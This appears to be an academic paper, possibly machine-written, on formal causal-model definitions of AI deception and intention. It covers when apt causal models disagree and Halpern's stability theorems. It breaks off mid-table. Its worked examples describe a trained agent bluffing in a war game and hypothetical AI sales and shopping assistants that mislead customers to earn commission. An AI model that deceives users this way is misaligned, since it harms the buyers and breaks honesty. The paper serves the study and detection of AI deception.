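# When acceptable causal models disagree about whether an AI system deceived

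## What counts as deception in a causal model, and which models are apt

Formal work on AI systems has borrowed a definition of deception from philosophy, in which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you don't share. Applying this definition to an AI system requires settling what the system caused and what it intended. One way is to write down a causal model of the episode (a set of variables, with equations for how each variable responds when someone sets the others from outside) and use it to determine whether the system deceived. But any episode has more than one causal model. Philosophers of causation have proposed criteria for which models are suitable, or *apt*, but several models of one episode may meet these criteria and still give different verdicts.

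This could happen in the war game, a signalling game on which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained a simple learning agent in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The agent sees whether it is strong or weak, then chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice but not the strength, then attacks or holds off. When trained only to maximise its score, the agent learned to defend every time. In a round where it is weak, it defends and the opponent holds off, just as it would against a strong agent.

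One could say that the agent deceived the opponent, because it defended so that the opponent would not attack, and the opponent acted on something false. One could also say that it did not, because it aimed only to keep the opponent from attacking, whatever the opponent believed. Both sides could be right about every payoff and move. Sahbane and colleagues' graph has a variable for what the opponent does but none for what it believes. Someone who adds a belief variable can also ask about the agent's aims for that belief, and might reach a different answer about deception.

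Below, the *speaker* is the AI system whose honesty is in question, even when it "speaks" by holding a position. The *target* is whoever the speaker addresses.

### Variables, equations, interventions

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain causal models with a forest fire. Let $L$ be 1 if lightning strikes, $ML$ be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and $F$ be 1 if the forest burns. If either event is enough, the equation is $F = \max(L, ML)$; if the fire needs both, it is $F = \min(L, ML)$. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The values of $L$ and $ML$ determine $F$, but a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike.

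An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, on a night when lightning strikes, stopping the arsonist saves the forest if the fire needs both causes, but not if either is enough. Background variables represent whatever the equations leave unexplained, such as why the lightning struck, and a *setting* assigns a value to every background variable.

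Models of agents also need decision variables and utility variables. A decision variable has no equation until the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, supplies one. A utility variable records how good the outcome is for an agent. In the war game, the speaker is strong with probability 0.9. It gets a utility of 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak speaker or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

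### The definition and its test of belief

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, introduced the war game to illustrate a definition. They start from the philosopher Thomas Carson, for whom deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold, and they formalise it like this. A speaker $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if

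- $S$ intends to bring about $T$'s decision;
- $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
- $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

The last clause excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99% accurate sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. The player now has a false belief, and the umpire meant the player to act on the call, but nobody would say the umpire deceived anyone.

Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it knew $\phi$ to be true, and would have acted differently had it known $\phi$ to be false. To test this, one compares the actual game with an altered one in which the agent observes whether $\phi$ holds. They chose this notion, which philosophers call acceptance, to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. Under this definition, an agent that bets on $\phi$ merely because the odds are good counts as believing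 it. An agent whose action never varies with $\phi$ has no belief about $\phi$, even if it can observe whether $\phi$ holds. Both cases occur in the war game. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may fail to identify beliefs and intentions, and that a yes-or-no notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a graded one.

### Intention as an inequality

The remaining term to define is "intends". The 2023 paper briefly defines an agent as intending to influence a variable if it would have decided differently had the effect already been in place. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact version. In its example, Alice waters her plants with the intention that they grow, because she would not bother if they were going to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. The damage to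 the car is a side effect, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows. Let $\hat\pi$ be an alternative from its *reference set*, the collection of policies it could have followed instead. Let $Y$ be some set of variables, and let $W$ list, for each variable in $Y$, the settings in which one holds it at the value that $\pi$ would have given it. The agent intends the outcomes of $Y$ in those settings if, for some $\hat\pi$ in the reference set,

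$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and no smaller $Y$ or $W$ would do. On the left stands what the agent expects to earn from its actual policy. On the right stands what the alternative would earn if the outcomes in $Y$ came out, in the listed settings, exactly as the actual policy makes them come out. If the alternative is then at least as good, those outcomes were what the agent had to gain by choosing $\pi$ over $\hat\pi$.

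The "no smaller" condition is the *minimality clause*, and without it almost everything would count as intended. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help, to look generous and to get the tax deduction, but wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Giving also puts her on the mailing list for a newsletter. If all four outcomes were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she might as well keep the money. The same is true if only the first three were guaranteed, so the clause excludes the newsletter from what she intends. It also excludes unnecessary settings in the same way.

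The 2024 version also fixes a fault in a rule that the 2023 paper kept from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose work both papers build on. Under that rule, an agent intends the *best* possible outcome of a variable it influences. If a recommender system is scored by watch time and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, sleep is the recommender's best outcome. The older rule therefore implies that the recommender intends the user to sleep, even though it has no influence over that outcome. The inequality avoids this result because no alternative policy would have changed anything in the settings where the user sleeps.

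Anyone applying this definition must choose a reference set of policies and decide whose causal model to use. The definition doesn't specify which policies belong in the reference set. Ward and colleagues take the model to represent the agent's own view of the world, because a man on his way to kill his uncle has not killed him intentionally if he runs over an apparent stranger who turns out to be his uncle.

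### The war game, worked through

In the equilibrium that Ward, Toni and Belardinelli consider, the speaker always defends, and the target attacks if and only if it sees a retreat. The speaker's alternative is the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. The payoffs are as follows.

| Speaker's policy | Earns when strong (0.9) | Earns when weak (0.1) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
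| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A weak speaker that defends gives up the 1 it would have had for retreating but avoids losing 2 to an attack. The honest policy yields 2.8, less than the 2.9 from defending even when weak. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would yield 3.0, which is more than 2.9. The inequality therefore holds, and the speaker intended "no attack".

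When the speaker is strong, the honest policy defends and the target holds off anyway, so guaranteeing no attack in that setting leaves the honest policy at 2.8 and the inequality fails. Guaranteeing no attack in the weak setting alone raises the honest policy to 3.0. By the minimality clause, the speaker therefore intends "no attack" only when it is weak, which seems right.

Let $\phi$ be "the speaker is strong". The target never attacks a speaker who defends, which is how it would act if it knew $\phi$ to be true, and it would attack if it knew $\phi$ to be false. By the test for belief, it therefore believes $\phi$, and it is mistaken in one round in ten. The speaker defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not respond to $\phi$, and by the same test it does not believe $\phi$. Nor does it believe that it is weak, although it can see that it is. At this step, Sahbane and colleagues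 print "weak" where the definition calls for "strong", but the result is unaffected because the speaker believes neither. All the clauses hold, so the speaker deceives the target in the rounds where the speaker is weak.

This deception is rather unlike an ordinary lie. A speaker who defends no matter what gives the target no information, so the target's confidence stays at 0.9 and its false belief is the one it would have had with no signal at all. The speaker only withholds the retreat that would have corrected the target. The belief still depends on the speaker's choice, since the target would have attacked if the speaker had retreated, and that dependence is enough for the verdict of deception.

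### Intending a decision and intending a belief

Carson's sentence requires the deceiver to intend the false belief, whereas the formal definition requires the speaker to intend the target's *decision*; the target must hold the false belief, but the speaker need not intend it. We call the first the *belief form* and the second the *decision form*.

The 2023 paper moves between them. In one of its examples, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel, and another submarine ends up with the wrong position for the minefield. The paper says this is not deception because the sender did not intend the false belief, which is an argument from the belief form. Other work also moves between the two. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on agents that detect when a cleverer agent is manipulating them, describes deceptive behaviour as aiming to get another agent to act for the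 deceiver's benefit. But it formally defines a deceptive policy as one that knowingly installs a false belief, which also changes the other agent's behaviour "in useful cases". The logical tradition leans towards belief. One of the definitions collected in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) has the speaker act with the overall intention that the hearer come to believe something.

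The decision form is practical because an evaluator can observe decisions, but read strictly, it is too broad. Suppose a customer mistakenly believes, from something in a magazine, that a car was built in Germany, and would not buy it otherwise. A salesman who knows it wasn't offers an honest discount and makes the sale. He intended the customer's decision, the customer's belief is false, and he does not share it, so every clause holds even though he did not cause the belief. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli explain their second clause as saying that the target *is caused* to have the belief, which would exclude this case, but the clause as stated does not include the word "caused".

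The belief form avoids this problem but has another. To test whether a speaker intends to cause a belief, we hold the belief fixed and ask whether the speaker would still act the same way. This requires a variable for the belief that is separate from the decision. The war game as drawn has no such variable, and the behavioural test infers the belief from the decision itself, so we can't fix the belief without also fixing the decision. We therefore can't use that model to test whether the speaker intended a false belief.

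### Actual cause

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An actual cause is a cause of a particular outcome on a particular occasion, such as this match causing this fire, rather than matches causing fires in general. It follows that if the decision is not an actual cause in that model, the agent did not intentionally cause the outcome. Anything about a model that affects verdicts on causation can therefore affect verdicts on deception too.

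The simplest test for an actual cause is *but-for dependence*, which courts use. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

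Under the 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock use, a cause must meet four conditions. First, the candidate cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, there must be a contingency, meaning a way of holding other variables fixed, perhaps at values they did not actually have, under which changing the candidate would have removed the outcome. Third, with the candidate at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under all or any part of that contingency, even if any of the variables on the path from cause to outcome are returned to their actual values. Fourth, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "dropped a match and sneezed" does not qualify.

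We can first apply this to a coarse model with three variables: Suzy throws ($ST$), Billy throws ($BT$) and the bottle shatters ($BS$). Its equation is $BS = \max(ST, BT)$. Suzy's throw is a cause because, under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters if and only if she throws. But the equation treats both throws alike, so by the same reasoning Billy's throw is also a cause.

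Now add two variables, Suzy's rock hits ($SH$) and Billy's rock hits the intact bottle ($BH$):

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = \min(BT,\, 1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

Suzy's throw still passes the test, but Billy's now fails. Under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, the bottle breaks if Billy throws and survives if he doesn't. But $BH$ lies on the path from Billy's throw to the bottle, and its actual value was 0 because his rock never touched the glass. If we reset $BH$ to 0 while Suzy still does not throw, the bottle survives even when Billy throws. No other contingency makes his throw a cause. Billy's throw is therefore a cause in the coarse model but not in the fine model, although the children do the same things in both.

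### What makes a model apt

Halpern and Hitchcock consider the fine model better here, but they deny that nature supplies a uniquely correct set of variables in general. Woodward's *The problem of variable choice* (2016) starts from the same two ideas, that causal conclusions depend on the variables used and that some choices of variables are still better than others. Criteria for judging which choices are better have accumulated piecemeal, and the second part of McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* surveys them. According to McDonald, writers on the metaphysics of causation all accept the first three criteria below (she counts exclusive and exhaustive values as two) and debate all the others.

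**Accuracy** requires that everything a model represents as true of the episode is true. A model with $F = \max(L, ML)$ is inaccurate for a damp forest that burns only when lightning and a lit match occur together, because it implies that lightning alone would start a fire.

A variable's values must be **exclusive and exhaustive**, meaning that it takes exactly one of them at a time. Suppose we replaced $SH$ and $BH$ with a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. Both rocks could hit, or neither could, and the variable has no value for either case. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that in this model the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw under any contingency.

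**Independence.** Different variables must stand for things that can vary separately, with no logical tie between them. If Martha says "hello" loudly, then she says "hello", so a model with a variable for each would allow an intervention on which she says it loudly without saying it. Everyone accepts this principle, which McDonald calls distinctness, but how to apply it is unsettled. She describes a train that can reach a station by the left or right track. With one train, "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" exclude each other, so they cannot be separate variables, and switching the points is not a cause of the arrival. If we allow that there could have been a second train, they can be separate variables, and switching the points is a cause. The principle does not determine how many trains there could have been.

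A model should represent only **serious possibilities**. Suppose some plants die for lack of water. They would have lived if the Queen had watered them, so on a simple counterfactual test, her failure to water them caused their deaths. A model avoids this result if it leaves out the possibility that the Queen waters the plants. The controversy is over who decides which possibilities are serious. If that depends on people's interests and expectations, then actual causation depends partly on people, which some philosophers do not accept.

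**Stability** requires that the verdict not flip merely because someone adds a variable. The coarse model of the rock throwers fails this test, since Billy's throw stops being a cause once we add $SH$ and $BH$. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an endless series of ever larger models in which the verdict keeps changing (Halpern later proved that it can), and remark that a lawyer could fairly object to anyone who rested a case on the seventh model. McDonald finds that philosophers generally want stability to follow from some other condition, and that few think it can stand on its own. The proposals also differ on whether the verdict must survive removing variables as well as adding them, and on whether the change that matters is from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes".

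**Normality.** An assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard puts antidote in it, and the victim lives. Most people would not call the antidote a cause of the survival. But the equations have the same form as those of the forest fire (the victim lives if there is no poison or there is antidote), so a definition that uses only the equations must treat the antidote as it treats the lightning. The remedy is to rank possible situations from more to less normal, which is called a *normality order*, and to count a contingency only if the situation it creates is at least as normal as what actually happened.

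This is easier to state than to apply. Halpern and Hitchcock rank a cup with neither substance as most normal, a cup with one of them next and a cup with both last, and conclude that the antidote is no longer a cause. But on that ranking it is still a cause, because the contingency requires poison without antidote, which is as normal as what actually happened, antidote without poison. To reach their conclusion, one must also judge that poisoning is less normal than taking precautions, which is plausible but not part of the ranking. They acknowledge that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking what actually happened as sufficiently normal. In the first part of *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald reports that some critics find the use of normality rankings untenable or psychologically implausible, while others think better criteria for choosing variables would make it unnecessary.

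**Apt models should not contain artificial variables.** Everyone alive today has the property of being such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC. If a model includes a variable for whether some living person has that property, the variable comes out as a cause of Plato's grief. Allowing only intrinsic properties, those a thing has regardless of anything else, would exclude this variable, but then Xanthippe's becoming a widow could not count as a cause of her sadness. A looser ban on gerrymandered properties fits ordinary judgement better, though McDonald notes that it is vague.

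From here on, an *apt* model is an accurate one that meets all of these criteria, including the disputed ones. This is stricter than many philosophers would want, but if two models passed only the agreed tests and disagreed, a defender of stability or normality could reply that one of them should have been excluded.

### Disagreement and ignorance

Some disputes about whether a system deceived are not about which model to use. Suppose two evaluators watch the war game. One thinks the target attacks whenever it sees a retreat, and the other thinks it attacks only half the time. If the second is right, a weak speaker who retreats can expect 2 instead of 1, and the honest policy earns 2.9, the same as always defending, even with nothing held fixed. By the minimality clause, the speaker then did not intend to prevent an attack. The evaluators reach opposite verdicts using the same variables,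 and a few hundred more rounds would show which of them has the equation wrong.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables is partly up to the modeller, but once it is made, the world determines which equations are correct. The modeller may be uncertain about the equations (does smoking cause cancer?) or about the setting (did this patient smoke?). Halpern and Hitchcock suggest putting probabilities on both models and settings, and using these to work out the probability that one thing caused another. An evaluator could likewise estimate the probability that a system deceived, and more evidence would move it towards 0 or 1.

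*Residual disagreement* is disagreement that no such evidence would remove. Suppose two evaluators agree on every payoff, probability and move in the war game, but differ on whether the target's belief should have its own variable. If both of their models are apt and the verdicts differ, playing more rounds would not resolve the disagreement. They would need a reason to prefer one model, or a rule for combining the two. The rock throwers are not an example of residual disagreement, though people often cite them as one. The coarse model leaves out whose rock arrived first, and anyone who learns that fact has grounds to give up the model.

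## What can be proved about apt models that disagree

Adding two variables to the model of the rock throwers turned Billy's throw from a cause into a non-cause. If adding more variables could make it a cause again, and adding still more could reverse that, no model could meet the stability criterion. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2016) proves that such repeated reversals are possible and identifies conditions that prevent them.

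Changing the episode a model describes can change its verdict. For example, Billy's throw becomes a cause again if we give it a second route to the bottle. Halpern therefore considers only *conservative extensions*, which add variables to a model but keep the same background variables and leave every relation among the old variables unchanged. He compares this to looking at a situation through a better magnifying glass. He also proves that a model and its conservative extension agree on every claim about the effects of interventions, provided the claim mentions only the old variables.

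### A verdict on causation can alternate forever

The construction starts with two events, $A$ and $B$, which both happen and do not influence each other. The actual value of every variable added later is also 1.

| Model | New variable | $B$ fails to happen if | Is $A$ a cause of $B$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | none | never | no |
| $M_1$ | $X_1$ | $A = 0$ and $X_1 = 0$ | yes |
| $M_2$ | $Y_1$, which copies $X_1$ | $A = 0$ and $X_1 = Y_1 = 0$, or $A = 1$ and $X_1 \neq Y_1$ | no |
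| $M_3$ | $X_2$ | as in $M_2$, or $A = 0$ and $X_2 = 0$ | yes |

In $M_1$, $B$ still happens whatever we do to $A$, provided we leave $X_1$ alone, so the extension is conservative. But $A$ is now a cause of $B$, because under the contingency $X_1 = 0$, $B$ happens if and only if $A$ does.

$M_2$ blocks this contingency. As long as $Y_1$ copies $X_1$, the two never differ, and the old variables behave as they did in $M_1$. However, Halpern and Pearl's definition requires the outcome to still occur when we return variables on the path to their actual values. If we hold $X_1$ at 0 and return $Y_1$ to 1, the two differ, and $B$ fails even though $A$ happened. Holding both at 0 doesn't help, because the outcome must also occur when we stop holding either one. So $A$ is no longer a cause. $M_3$ then adds a new variable that works as $X_1$ did, $M_4$ adds a copy of it, and so on without end.

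Halpern's remarks about assassins suggest an illustration of this, based on the bodyguard's antidote. If nobody could have poisoned the cup, the antidote did not cause the victim's survival. If we add an assassin who could have poisoned it but refrained, the antidote becomes a cause. If we then add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, the antidote stops being a cause, because there was no poison to neutralise. Next we add a second assassin with a different poison.

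Halpern calls the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but doesn't think it is a problem in practice. A child who believes that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle should change their causal judgements after learning that the rock has to hit it. But he thinks few discoveries of this kind remain, and that most variables we might still add would matter only in very abnormal circumstances.

### What normality secures

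Halpern makes this precise with two assumptions about the normality order. The first is that the old situations compare in normality with what actually happened in the same way in both the smaller and the larger model. The second is that the larger model *respects the equations* for the new variables, meaning that a situation is never normal enough to serve as a contingency if a new variable takes a value other than the one its equation would give it. In $M_1$, this rules out $X_1 = 0$, so $A$ is still not a cause.

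Under these assumptions, he proves that if a single event is not a cause in one model, it is not a cause in any conservative extension of that model. He does not prove the same for causes. A conservative extension can still change the answer for Billy's throw from "yes" to "no", but further conservative extensions cannot change it back.

The verdict on a possible cause made of several events can change slightly more often as variables are added to the model. Suppose someone votes, two scanners each record the vote, and a further device registers it if both scanners did. The candidate wins if the person votes, the first scanner records the vote or the device registers it. In this model the first scanner's record is a cause of the win, so "both scanners recorded the vote" is not, because the second scanner's record is superfluous. If we add a variable for whether the first scanner made up for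 a missing vote, that scanner's record alone stops being a cause and the pair becomes one. If we also add a similar variable for the device, the pair stops being a cause. The verdict on the pair therefore changes from "no" to "yes" and back to "no". Halpern proves that the sequence "yes", "no", "yes" is impossible even for compound causes.

Halpern admits that the assumption about new variables is strong. To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we imagine that neither child throws, although the background variables dictate that both do. This seems acceptable because there is nothing abnormal about children not throwing rocks. The assumption rules out similar departures from what the background variables dictate for new variables, and so treats whatever actually happened to them as normal. Halpern defends this by arguing that the variables we leave out typically took their expected values,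 which is why we didn't notice them. This is less reassuring in cases of deception, where we may have missed a variable because somebody hid it.

### A verdict on intention can change only once

The inequality in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention behaves in the opposite way. We derive this by applying Halpern's lemma to that definition; neither they nor Halpern point it out.

Suppose an agent intends an outcome in some model. Then there is a set of outcomes $Y$, including that one, such that guaranteeing $Y$ would make an alternative policy at least as good as the actual one, and guaranteeing any proper subset of $Y$ would not. Now suppose we add variables conservatively, without changing the agent's options, its utilities, the probabilities or what it observes. Both sides of the inequality concern only old variables, so by the lemma they keep their values, both for $Y$ and for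 each of its proper subsets. $Y$ is therefore still a minimal set that satisfies the inequality, and the agent still intends the outcome.

A "no" verdict on intention can become a "yes" when a conservative extension adds variables, because an outcome that belonged to no minimal set may belong to one that includes a new variable. Since a "yes" is preserved, the verdict can change at most once along any series of conservative extensions.

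The alternation theorem is consistent with Ward and colleagues' result that an agent's decision is an actual cause of whatever it intentionally causes. They prove this by showing but-for dependence of the outcome on the decision. That dependence involves only old variables, so it also holds in every conservative extension. Halpern's alternating verdicts concern events that qualify as causes only under some contingency.

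This example shows how the answer to whether a system deceived can change from "no" to "yes". Suppose an AI sales assistant can send a customer one of two messages about a used car. The misleading message makes the customer falsely believe that the car has had only one owner ($B$), and its friendly tone also wins the customer's trust ($N$). The plain message does neither. The customer buys only if both $B$ and $N$ hold, and a sale earns the assistant 10. The assistant sends the misleading message.

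One model has variables for the message, the false belief $B$ and the sale, but none for trust. In it, the customer buys if $B$ is present and the message was the misleading one. If we hold $B$ fixed and send the plain message instead, there is no sale and the assistant earns 0. If the sale were guaranteed, the plain message would be just as good, so the assistant intends the sale. Also guaranteeing the belief would be unnecessary, so the assistant does not intend the false belief.

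Now add $N$. The customer buys if $B$ and $N$ are both present, and the assistant's earnings from the plain message are as follows.

| Held in place | Plain message earns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 |
| $N$ | 0 |
| $B$ and $N$ | 10 |

Together, $B$ and $N$ make the plain message as good as the misleading one, and neither is enough alone, so they form a minimal set and the assistant intends both. The messages, the customer and the money are the same in both models. But if the assistant doesn't share the false belief, it deceives in the larger model and not in the smaller one, according to the belief form of the definition. The decision form is unaffected, because the assistant intends the sale in both.

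The two models don't produce residual disagreement, though. The smaller model's "no" changes when $N$ is added, so the stability criterion excludes that model. The larger model's "yes" will stay the same under any conservative addition. This assumes that trust is a legitimate variable, which it seems to be, since a customer can trust a plain-spoken seller or distrust a friendly one.

### Two stable models with a common extension must agree

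The same reasoning applies beyond the car sale. Suppose two models of an episode, $M_1$ and $M_2$, are stable, meaning that each keeps its verdict in every apt extension, and some apt model $M_3$ extends both. Then $M_3$ must give the same verdict as $M_1$ and the same verdict as $M_2$, so $M_1$ and $M_2$ agree. Two stable models can therefore disagree only if no apt model extends both. We also derive this argument here, and it is little more than the stability criterion applied twice.

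We would ordinarily expect the two models to have a common extension. We can pool their variables and use equations that match how those variables actually depend on one another. If each original model correctly predicts what happens when we set its own variables, an accurate pooled model must make the same predictions, so it is a conservative extension of both.

One obstacle is that some variables cannot stand in the same model. They may have a logical tie between them, as "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" do when there can be only one train. Or the models may differ in something that adding variables does not change:

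- the range of values that a variable can take;
- the options the speaker could have chosen instead;
- the norms that rank situations;
- the point of view that the model represents, such as the speaker's or an evaluator's.

Cases of residual disagreement therefore have to come from one of these sources, if both models really are stable and describe the same background.

A conservative extension keeps the background variables fixed, but Halpern notes that modellers also choose which variables to put in the background. He discusses a model of the 2000 US presidential election in which Nader caused Gore to lose and, less plausibly, Gore caused Nader to lose. The implausible verdict disappears if we assume that enough Bush and Gore voters would never change their minds, and move their votes into the background. Neither the original model nor the revised one is a conservative extension of the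 other, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly.

Ward and colleagues also give every variable its own background variable, so adding a variable normally adds a new source of chance. This can undo a "yes". In the war game, a guarantee of no attack had to raise the honest policy's value from 2.8 to at least 2.9. Suppose we add a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and affects nothing. The weak setting, which has probability 0.1, splits into "weak and heads" at 0.06 and "weak and tails" at 0.04. A guarantee is worth 2 to a weak, honest speaker, so a guarantee only on heads raises the value to 2.92, which is enough, while one only on tails raises it to 2.88, which isn't. A guarantee on both is therefore no longer minimal, because heads alone is enough.

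If the target's move is the only thing we may guarantee, the speaker now intends "no attack" when it is weak and the coin lands heads, but not when it is weak and the coin lands tails. This is absurd, since the coin has nothing to do with the game. A weaker kind of persistence holds if the new chance variable doesn't affect the old variables. The speaker then still intends the outcome in at least part of each setting where it did before, but a verdict about a particular round can change. We could refuse to add irrelevant coins, but it would be harder to exclude random variation in something relevant, such as how readily a customer trusts a seller.

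### Whether a stable model has to exist

The argument also assumes that there are stable models to compare, and there may be none if causation is defined without normality. Every model in Halpern's sequence has an extension that gives the opposite verdict, so if all those extensions were apt, no model in the sequence would be stable.

For intention, a stable model always exists if the background stays fixed. A model that meets the other criteria for aptness may have an extension that also meets them and yields a "yes". If it does, that extension is stable, because a "yes" is permanent. If it doesn't, the original model's "no" is stable. A "yes" is easier to establish, because a single suitable model is enough to show that a speaker intended a false belief, while showing that it did not requires ruling out every suitable variable that nobody has thought of yet.

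A permanent "yes" can also be wrong. In the earlier example, Bob's garage fire destroyed Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose the insurer pays if there is a fire brigade report and some burnt property nearby, and Alice's car counts as such property. In a model with variables for the fire, the car and the payment, Bob does not intend to destroy the car, because a burnt car without a fire at the garage would bring no report and so no payment. In a model that also has a variable for the report, holding both the report and the burnt car in place gets Bob paid without setting the fire, and neither alone would be enough. The car and the report therefore form a minimal set, so in this model Bob intended to destroy the car.

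This seems wrong. Bob's own burnt garage would have satisfied the insurer, and he had no use for Alice's car. The garage and the report also form a minimal set, but the definition requires only that an outcome belong to *some* minimal set, so a redundant piece of evidence is enough to make the car's destruction count as intended. No later conservative addition can reverse this verdict. Worse, under the stability criterion we should discard the smaller model, which gave the right answer. Stability therefore favours the less plausible verdict here, although it favoured the more plausible one in the car sale.

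Bob's case follows a general recipe. Suppose an episode involves no chance, and the agent had an alternative that was worse for it and under which some outcome would have been different. We can add a variable $Z$ that records whether the agent took its actual option. We then change the payoff only for the case where the agent takes the alternative but the outcome and $Z$ both keep their actual values. In that case, the agent now gets the payoff it got in the actual episode. The equations never produce this combination on their own, so the extension is conservative. But in the extended model, the agent intends the outcome, even if it didn't in the original. If every conservative extension were apt, then no such outcome would be a side effect in an episode without chance.

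The accuracy requirement rules out most of these constructions, because the altered payoff has to be true of the world. The ban on artificial variables rules out others, though it is vague. Halpern meets a similar difficulty elsewhere in his paper, where he proves that suitable extra variables can always replace a clause that he and Pearl had added to their definition of causation. He concedes that the variables in his proof can be unnatural, and that there does not always seem to be a natural substitute. But neither restriction rules out the construction in Bob's case, because a fire brigade report is an ordinary variable and its equation could be true.

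If we borrowed Halpern's assumption about normality, we could not hold a new variable at a value its equation would not give it. This would remove the bad verdict about the car, because we could not hold the report in place without a fire, and the car would remain a side effect. It would also remove the good verdict about the sales assistant, because we could not hold the customer's trust in place after a plain message, and the assistant would no longer intend the false belief.

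### Rules for which variables a model needs

Some philosophers have tried to make verdicts depend less on the modeller by saying which variables a model must contain. McDonald does this in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, partly to avoid relying on norms. She argues that there are many kinds of norm, which can conflict, and that causation would no longer be independent of human minds if it depended on things like who may borrow pens from a department office. Halpern agrees that adding a variable for whether the poison was neutralised arguably handles the antidote case better than ranking situations by normality. But he doubts that extra variables can replace normality everywhere, and notes that nobody has proved that they can.

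McDonald's rule, *Evident Mediation*, distinguishes variables that fully mediate between two others from variables that partially mediate. When Suzy alone throws a rock at a window, "the rock hits" *fully mediates* between her throw and the shattering, because once we know whether the rock hit, the throw makes no further difference. We can leave such variables out, and we have to leave out most of them, because any process has more intermediate stages than a finite model can hold. A variable *partially mediates* if it lies on one path between the two others and another path goes around it. For example, whether poison was neutralised depends on whether there was poison, but even with neutralisation held fixed at "no", survival still depends on the poison. The rule requires a model to include every partially mediating variable that can be added without making the model inaccurate. It therefore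 excludes the simple model of the antidote, and in the larger model the antidote is not a cause.

She finds a similar idea in Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021). As she describes it, Gallow holds that an apt model stays apt when an inessential variable is removed, and that the main way for a variable to be inessential is to be fully mediating. This doesn't settle what to do if the starting model already omits something essential. Norms also play a role in Gallow's theory, so two modellers with different norms could presumably still disagree.

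Neither McDonald's rule nor Gallow's settles whether the assistant in the car sale intended the false belief. That verdict depends on whether the model includes a variable for trust. If we add trust to the model that already has a variable for the false belief, the message affects the sale only through belief and trust, so trust fully mediates between the message and the sale. McDonald's rule therefore allows us to leave trust out, and on Gallow's rule, if the model with trust is apt, so is the model without it. McDonald's rule does exclude a model with only the message and the sale, because either belief or trust would partially mediate between them if we added it alone. Adding either one satisfies the rule and makes the other optional.

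This doesn't count against the rules as accounts of causation, which is what they were meant to be, because the misleading message causes the sale in all of these models. But an evaluator can't assume that a variable that is harmless to omit when judging causation is also harmless to omit when judging intention.

*Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers 2021) takes a different approach and studies when two models are equivalent. McDonald's survey lists it among the papers that treat conflicting causal verdicts from models of the same situation as a problem. For intention, a test of equivalence would have to look beyond the variables that two models share. The two models of the car sale agree on every intervention on the message, the belief and the sale, but disagree about whether the assistant intended the belief.

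## Worked cases where the choice of variables changes the verdict

Two stable models of an episode can disagree only if no apt model extends both, and one way to get such a pair is to choose variables that are logically related. We constructed the two cases below to produce such pairs, and we invented their numbers. In one, two evaluators describe a buyer's decision at different levels of detail. In the other, they disagree about whether a chart and a table are values of one variable or need separate variables.

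### A jacket that may not be waterproof

An AI shopping assistant always tells buyers that a shop's premium jacket is waterproof, which is true 80% of the time. Its recommendation opens the shop's page, where the buyer can choose the premium jacket, a basic jacket or nothing. The assistant's only alternative is to recommend nothing, and then the buyer never sees the page and buys nothing. The assistant earns 1 for any purchase. The buyer gets 10 from a premium jacket that is waterproof, −6 from one that leaks, 1 from the basic jacket and 0 from no jacket.

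Let $\phi$ be "the premium jacket is waterproof". The assistant makes this claim about every premium jacket, so hearing it leaves the buyer's confidence at 80%. This jacket leaks, and the buyer buys it.

We test whether the buyer believed $\phi$, in Ward and colleagues' sense, by comparing what the buyer did with what they would have done if they had known whether $\phi$ was true.

| What the buyer knows | Premium earns | Basic earns | None earns | Jacket chosen | Buy or not |
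|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi$ is 80% likely | 6.8 | 1 | 0 | premium | buy |
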